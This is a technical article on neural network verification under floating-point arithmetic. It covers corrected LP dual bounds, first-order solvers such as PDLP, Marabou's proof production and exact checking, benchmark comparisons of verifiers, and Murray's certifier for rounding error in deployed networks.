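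The repair can also lose information from branching. Splitting a neuron adds the condition s ≤ 0 or s ≥ 0 to the LP, and the LP's optimum may depend on this condition, but the basic backward pass ignores it. To use it, the verifier can keep the solver's multiplier on the condition and include it in the coefficient on s before moving to the previous layer. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) gives a backward pass of this kind for extra constraints that link several neurons. Its bound holds for any nonnegative multipliers on those constraints.

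### Other ways to regain tightness

The layered repair requires the least computation of the remedies for errors in the solver's multipliers, but some of the others also tighten the relaxation itself.

| Remedy | Extra work | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Layered repair | About one backward pass per bound | Hidden reduced costs fall to rounding size |
| Tolerance of 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁶ | More simplex steps | Worst case becomes 1,000 times smaller |
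| Iterative refinement | Another LP with the same matrix in each round | Each round adds correct digits |
| Tighter neuron bounds | Two backward passes or two LPs per neuron | Narrower ranges and smaller triangles |
| Branching | Two subproblems in place of one | One neuron loses its triangle |

A smaller tolerance is easy to try, but solvers rarely allow values much below 10⁻⁹ and may not reach even that on an ill-conditioned LP. Refinement can achieve smaller errors, and makes most sense when a bound fails only narrowly and the layered repair hasn't helped, for instance because α is wrong.

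Tighter neuron bounds improve both the correction and the LP, but solving LPs to get them takes a lot of computation. Salman and colleagues did this for every hidden neuron, and their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. Backward passes take much less computation but give looser bounds.

Murray's experiments suggest how much narrower ranges can help. His certifier subtracts a limit on the rounding errors from running the network in single precision, and this limit grows with the size of the neurons' outputs. In networks with five hidden layers trained on a physics task, the subtraction reduced the share of inputs certified by 0.42 percentage points with 128 neurons per layer and by 5.93 points with 1,024. Replacing worst-case estimates of the outputs with limits based on measured values recovered 77% to 83% of the loss. These errors come from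 running the network, not from an LP solver, but bound-shift multiplies errors by ranges in a similar way.

Branching narrows ranges too. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) shows that fixing a neuron's binary variable at 0 has the same effect on the relaxation as setting its upper bound u to 0. This narrows the range of s to [l, 0] and removes any loss from z. Branching only to recover a loss of 0.001 would be wasteful, but a verifier that has to branch anyway gets this benefit without extra work. Once every neuron is fixed, none are left to split, so a bound that still fails narrowly needs refinement or an exact solver.

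### First-order solvers for very large programs

The simplex method has to factorise matrices, which may take too much time and memory if a network has millions of neurons. First-order solvers avoid factorising. The best known, Google's PDLP, repeatedly multiplies vectors by the constraint matrix and moves the results back within their bounds, operations that suit graphics processors well.

The drawback of first-order methods is accuracy. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) notes that researchers traditionally considered these methods incapable of high accuracy, although PDLP has performed well in practice. *Practical Large-Scale Linear Programming using Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient* (Applegate, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) tested PDLP on 383 general LPs with a target relative accuracy of 10⁻⁸ and a one-hour limit. PDLP missed the target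 on 49 of them, while SCS, another first-order solver, missed it on 227. *Reinforcement Learning to Accelerate Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient for Linear Programming* (2026) notes that the basic algorithm behind PDLP can still need many iterations to reach high accuracy.

A user may therefore accept a lower accuracy, such as 10⁻⁴. If every reduced cost in the illustrative network were wrong by that much, bound-shift could lose 100. A solver may instead limit the Euclidean length of the error vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. If that length is at most 10⁻⁴, the absolute values of 100,000 errors sum to at most about 0.03, so the loss is at most about 0.3.

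PDLP computes the "corrected dual objective" defined in Google's *Mathematical background for PDLP*. It recomputes the reduced costs from the multipliers and combines them with the variable bounds, as bound-shift does. Apart from rounding, the result is always a lower bound on the optimum, and it is always finite for a network LP with finite ranges.

PDLP also reports an ordinary dual objective, which is not always a lower bound. By default, PDLP treats a finite variable bound as infinite if the variable's current value is closer to zero than to that bound. In Google's OR-Tools 9.8 and later, it uses the variable's other bound instead, or zero if it treats both as infinite.

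The two-neuron network shows what can go wrong when the multiplier is again 0.501 and the LP solution is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. The correction should set s₁ to −2, but this bound is 3 away from the current value, so the rule uses 2 instead. Both bounds on x₂ count as infinite, so x₂ contributes nothing. The ordinary dual objective is then 0.501, above the LP's optimum of 0.5, and the corrected one is 0.496.

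Even the corrected value is not fully safe, because Google does not describe any directed rounding for it. A verifier should therefore compute the bound itself from PDLP's multipliers. It can also apply the layered repair, which discards the multipliers on the equations and keeps only the values of α. PDLP's α values will be less accurate than those from a simplex solver, so the repaired bound may still fall short of the optimum.

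### What experiments show

Cook and colleagues found that bound-shift usually loses very little on general MIPs. But larger losses occur even on tiny problems. In the stock-portfolio example of Guilbeau and colleagues, where the variables have upper limits between 1,000 and 2,500, the corrected code's bound was about 1% below the optimum. Neither result is strong evidence about networks, where the variables' ranges can grow from layer to layer.

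The closest measurement on networks comes from Murray's tests of GPUPoly, the verifier introduced in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*. GPUPoly works backward through the layers, much like the layered repair, but with interval coefficients. It also widens the result of every multiplication to allow for rounding when the network itself runs. Murray ran it on five image classifiers with 1,024 to 4,096 hidden neurons.

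In double precision, this extra widening changed the verdict on none of the 165,123 test images. Both versions rounded their intervals outward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GPUPoly's own rounding. But the errors are of similar size, so that rounding probably has very little effect too.

Single precision gave very different results. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and GPUPoly verified. In the middle column, GPUPoly computes in double precision but widens each product enough to cover a single-precision error in the network. In the last column, GPUPoly itself also computes in single precision.

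| Classifier | Double precision | Single-precision widening | All in single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photos) | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (62 characters) | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (47 characters) | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

Murray attributes the collapse in the last column to compounding rounding error. Each layer widens the intervals, and the next layer's weights multiply the extra width. Bound-shift after a layered repair would instead fix each multiplier at a single number and absorb the error at that neuron. It might lose less in single precision, but no one appears to have tested this.

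The loss would be fairly easy to measure directly. Researchers could take LPs from public verification problems, with triangles rounded outward, and solve each one with PDLP and with a simplex solver at tolerances of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. For each solution, they would compare the bound-shift value and the repaired value with the exact optimum. Recording the loss by layer would show whether it grows with depth. Counting the verdicts that change would show whether the loss matters, since a loss of 0.01 is harmless if every margin is either above 1 or below zero.

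The test should cover networks of several sizes, including some with tens of thousands of neurons. The exact optimum may be too hard to compute for these, in which case the objective value of a feasible point could be used instead. The test should also include subproblems from deep in the search tree. Few of the triangles remain there, so even a small correction could determine whether the verifier has to keep searching.

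## Which network verifiers produce corrected bounds, and what do these leave unproven?

Most network verifiers don't correct their bounds. Murray names seven, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, that assume exact arithmetic both in their own calculations and in the network. Marabou can, however, write a proof for another program to check, and the check is essentially bound-shift. A few other verifiers round outward. But even a safe bound usually applies to the network in exact arithmetic and doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network.

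A verifier needs a proof only when it reports that a property is true, since anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on it.

### How Marabou's proofs work

Marabou combines the simplex method with splitting on ReLUs. To prove a property, it adds the property's negation to the network's constraints and tries to show that no assignment satisfies them all. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extends Marabou to record a proof for each leaf of the search tree that it shows to be infeasible.

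The proof that a leaf is infeasible is a Farkas vector with one multiplier per equation. Marabou writes the equations as Ax = 0, so any weighted sum of their left-hand sides must also equal zero. If the variable bounds keep that sum below zero, the leaf has no solution. This is the infeasibility test from bound-shift with the signs reversed.

Their example, slightly simplified, is a network with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The first neuron receives s₁ = x₁ − x₂ and outputs z₁, and the second receives s₂ = −2z₁. The question is whether the second neuron can output a number between 0.25 and 0.5. In the leaf where both neurons are on, s₂ is at least 0 and the equations are

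x₁ − x₂ − s₁ = 0,

−2z₁ − s₂ = 0,

s₁ − z₁ = 0.

Marabou's multipliers are −2, 1 and −2, which give −2x₁ + 2x₂ − s₂ = 0. But the left-hand side is at most −2 × 2 + 2 × 1 − 0 = −2, so it cannot equal 0.

Small errors in the multipliers are harmless here. If the first multiplier were −2.001, s₁ would no longer cancel, and the sum would be −2.001x₁ + 2.001x₂ + 0.001s₁ − s₂. Since s₁ is at most 4, the sum is still at most −1.997.

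Marabou also tightens neuron bounds during the search, and these new bounds need proofs too. A run can include many thousands of tightenings, and storing a proof for each would take too much memory, so Marabou keeps two vectors per variable instead. These show how to derive the variable's current lower and upper bounds from the leaf's starting bounds. When Marabou derives a new bound from an equation, it combines the vectors of the bounds it used. In the example, the first equation gives s₁ ≥ 1. The third then gives z₁ ≥ 1, and the new vector represents the sum of the two equations.

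Some tightenings rely on the ReLU, which no linear equation can express. For instance, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its input is at most 5 too. The proof stores each such step as a lemma, with a vector that proves the output bound and the name of the rule that derives the input bound from it.

A separate checker then confirms that the starting constraints match the problem, that each split in the tree covers both cases, that each lemma follows a permitted rule, and that the vector at each leaf gives a contradiction.

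### How often the proofs pass, and how large they are

Isac and colleagues tested Marabou's proofs on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with four properties each. Marabou reported that 113 of the 180 properties held. Its proofs had 1.46 million leaves in total, and the check failed at 77 leaves across 16 proofs. The exact solver cvc5 then showed that all 77 leaves were infeasible, in under 20 seconds each. So Marabou's verdicts were right, but some of its vectors were too inaccurate to prove them.

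Hoen and Gleixner suggest the same combination of fast and exact solvers for mixed-integer programs. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually considerably faster than solving the problem.

Isac and colleagues report no file sizes, but with 300 equations and 8 bytes per multiplier, the vectors for 13,000 leaves can be roughly estimated at 31 megabytes. A network with 50,000 hidden neurons has at least 50,000 equations, so the same number of leaves would take over 5 gigabytes. Leaving out zeros would reduce these sizes, and including the lemmas would increase them.

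The number of leaves matters more than the size of each vector. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and that a full proof may need a lot of memory even for a small network. There may be no general way around this, because a method that always gave short proofs would settle a major open problem in complexity theory by showing that NP = coNP.

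The proofs also don't cover everything Marabou does. Marabou simplifies the problem before it starts recording the proof, so a mistake at that stage could go unnoticed. For the 2022 tests, Isac and colleagues had to switch off several methods for tightening neuron bounds. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) says that proof production still supported only some of the tool's features.

### Checking the proofs in exact arithmetic

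Marabou's own checker isn't fully safe either. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), it is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. If the largest possible value of a weighted sum is 10⁻¹⁷ but the checker computes −10⁻¹⁷, it accepts a leaf as infeasible even though the leaf may have a solution. Directed rounding would fix this, as it does for bound-shift.

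Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, used exact arithmetic instead. Their checker, Imarabou, is written in Imandra, a system for running programs and proving theorems about them. They proved that a leaf has no solution if its vector passes the test, that the two sides of a ReLU split cover every case, and that all eight of Marabou's lemma rules are valid. They did not prove that the whole checker is correct, and left that for future work.

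Imarabou and Marabou's checker both accepted all 90 proofs about a robot navigation network, but Imarabou took about 106 seconds per proof and Marabou's checker took about 0.05 seconds. Desmartin and colleagues think much of the 2,000-fold difference comes from data structures they chose to make the theorems easier to prove. Exact checking can be faster, as the checker for SCIP's certificates shows, although on different problems.

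### Verifiers that rely on a mixed-integer solver

MIPVerify and some other verifiers pass the network to a mixed-integer solver and accept its answer, even though most solvers make it hard to recheck the leaves of the branch-and-bound tree.

Tsao and Talbot tested the accuracy of Gurobi's solutions by giving it six equations with sines and cosines and comparing its answer with that of IBEX, an interval solver that encloses each solution in a tiny box. Three of Gurobi's six values were outside the box by at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is far smaller than any solver's tolerance. This confirms that Gurobi's solutions are approximate, but it is weak evidence that its verdicts on networks are wrong.

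FMIPVerify, a 2024 tool by Yang and colleagues, uses mixed-integer programming to verify a network as it runs in floating-point arithmetic. Murray describes its method as a real-interval abstraction, which represents each rounded result by a range of real numbers. The mixed-integer program still needs a safe dual bound, because the solver also rounds. The method seems hard to scale. Yang and colleagues tested it on images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

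### Verifiers that round outward

Outward rounding has been practical on large networks since at least 2020. Its intervals double the memory needed and require extra operations, but GPUPoly, the verifier from *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, could still verify a 34-layer network with nearly a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. It was at least 190 times faster than an earlier program that computed the same bounds on CPUs.

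GPUPoly doesn't split neurons, so it can't prove a property if its first bound is too loose. Verifiers that split neurons often get their final answer from a mixed-integer solver, which can undo the benefit of careful rounding earlier.

PyRAT rounds outward on a CPU, but its GPU version relies on PyTorch and can't round outward. Tsao and Talbot compared both versions with their interval solver JET and three other verifiers on the nine competition problems described earlier. They switched off the attacks that some verifiers use to find counterexamples quickly.

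| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, ordinary processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, graphics processor | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, either processor | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, ordinary processor | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics processor | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, ordinary processor | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, either processor | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Every error was an unsafe network reported as safe. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to floating-point arithmetic, though the comparison doesn't rule out ordinary bugs. α,β-CROWN made no mistakes on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, where it ran with attacks and a mixed-integer solver.

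The tools that account for rounding error gave no wrong answers on the nine problems but solved few of them. PyRAT spent much of its time switching the processor between rounding modes. NeuralSAT, which uses an uncorrected mixed-integer solver, did best. Nine problems are too few to estimate how often any of these tools is wrong, but the results show why a user might prefer an uncorrected verifier.

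### The deployed network rounds too

Even a safe bound computed from the exact weights applies only to the network evaluated in exact arithmetic. The deployed network rounds after nearly every operation, so its margin can be slightly lower than the one in the proof.

The size of the difference depends on the order of the operations. In Keil's example of adding 2⁻⁵³ to 1 twice, a property requiring the sum to be above 1 is true in exact arithmetic but false on a computer that adds from left to right.

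Each neuron in a network adds thousands of products, in an order that depends on the hardware and the software library. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, note that ONNX, a common file format for networks, doesn't fully specify how a computer will run one. Fast methods for computing convolutions also change the results, and some accelerators use numbers with only 16 or 8 bits.

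Rounding can change basic properties of a function, such as monotonicity. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases. But Manino and colleagues point out that in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003.

Murray found no false certificates for ordinary test images on three normally trained networks, but researchers have built networks for which certificates that assume exact arithmetic are false in practice.

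The most direct solution is to verify the program that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers returned a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so roughly one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The verifiers couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

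### Bounding the network's own rounding error

The alternative is to keep the proof about the exact network and separately bound how far the deployed network can differ from it. Murray's 2026 certifier does this for fully connected networks.

The certifier starts from a Lipschitz constant L rather than a linear program. L bounds how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. If the input moves by at most ε, the margin falls by at most Lε, so in exact arithmetic the property holds if the margin at the original input is greater than Lε.

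This argument fails for the deployed network because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore works through the layers and computes a limit D on the total rounding error after each one:

new D = α × old D + β.

The factor α bounds how much the layer can amplify an incoming error. In single precision, α nearly equals the layer's spectral norm. The term β bounds the new error that the layer adds, and it grows with the number and magnitude of the inputs to each neuron. At the network's input, D is zero. These bounds hold for any order of addition, as long as no number overflows, which the certifier also checks.

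In a layer with 1,000 inputs, single-precision rounding can change each product's contribution to the sum by a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁵, as calculated earlier. If the input vector has Euclidean length 10 and the matrix of the layer's absolute weights has a spectral norm of 5, the layer adds an error of at most about 0.003. If α is 1, the error bound for ten such layers is about 0.03.

The certifier has to subtract a rounding error twice. It computes the margin at the original input in floating-point arithmetic, so it first subtracts an error to get a lower bound on the exact margin there. It then subtracts Lε to bound the exact margin at the other permitted inputs, and a second error to bound the floating-point margin at those inputs.

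A verifier that uses linear programming would need to account for only the second error, since a safe dual bound already holds for every permitted input in exact arithmetic. For instance, if the safe bound on the margin is 0.05 and rounding can change the margin by at most 0.03, the deployed network's margin is at least 0.02. Murray doesn't test this combination, but the error limits don't depend on how the verifier gets its bound for the exact network. They assume that the permitted inputs lie in a ball, so the verifier would have to use a ball that contains its input box.

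### What the guarantee costs

The next table shows the percentage of test inputs that each network classified correctly and Murray's method certified. The middle column uses the worst-case limits. For the last column, the certifier also runs the network in double precision to measure the size of the values and the rounding error at the original input, then adds a small allowance for errors in that run.

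| Classifier | Exact arithmetic | Single precision, worst case | Single precision, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photos) | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (62 characters) | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (47 characters) | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

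The loss is below four percentage points except on CIFAR-10, where it is 19. The loss is greater there because the inputs are larger relative to the permitted change. Measured as vectors, the CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as long as the change, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. Rounding errors grow with the input, while Lε depends only on the change. On CIFAR-10, the average allowance for rounding was slightly larger than the average allowance for changes to the image. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same architecture.

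With measurements, Murray's certifier kept at least 98.3% of its certified images on four of the five image classifiers and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. GPUPoly, with the single-precision widening described earlier, came close to this only on MNIST, probably because it adds an error to every product, whereas Murray's certifier subtracts a single total from the margin. Murray's certifier was also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, compared with 92 to 547 milliseconds for GPUPoly on a graphics processor.

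These results may be better than those for other networks, because the tested networks were trained with a method designed for Lipschitz certification, which favours small values of L. An ordinary network could have much larger spectral norms, and the error limits would grow with them.

In double precision, accounting for rounding changed no verdicts, but in half precision the certifier couldn't certify any input. Half precision keeps 11 binary digits, so the bound on the relative error of a sum of 3,072 products is well above 100%.

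Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. The theory assumes that the computer rounds each operation separately to the nearest representable number. It doesn't cover hardware that fuses several operations into one, or accelerators that mix precisions. Murray avoided running the networks in TensorFlow, a standard machine-learning library, because it replaces extremely small single-precision numbers with zero. The certificates therefore apply only to a network that is run the way the theory describes, and a user who changes hardware or software has to check that its assumptions still hold.
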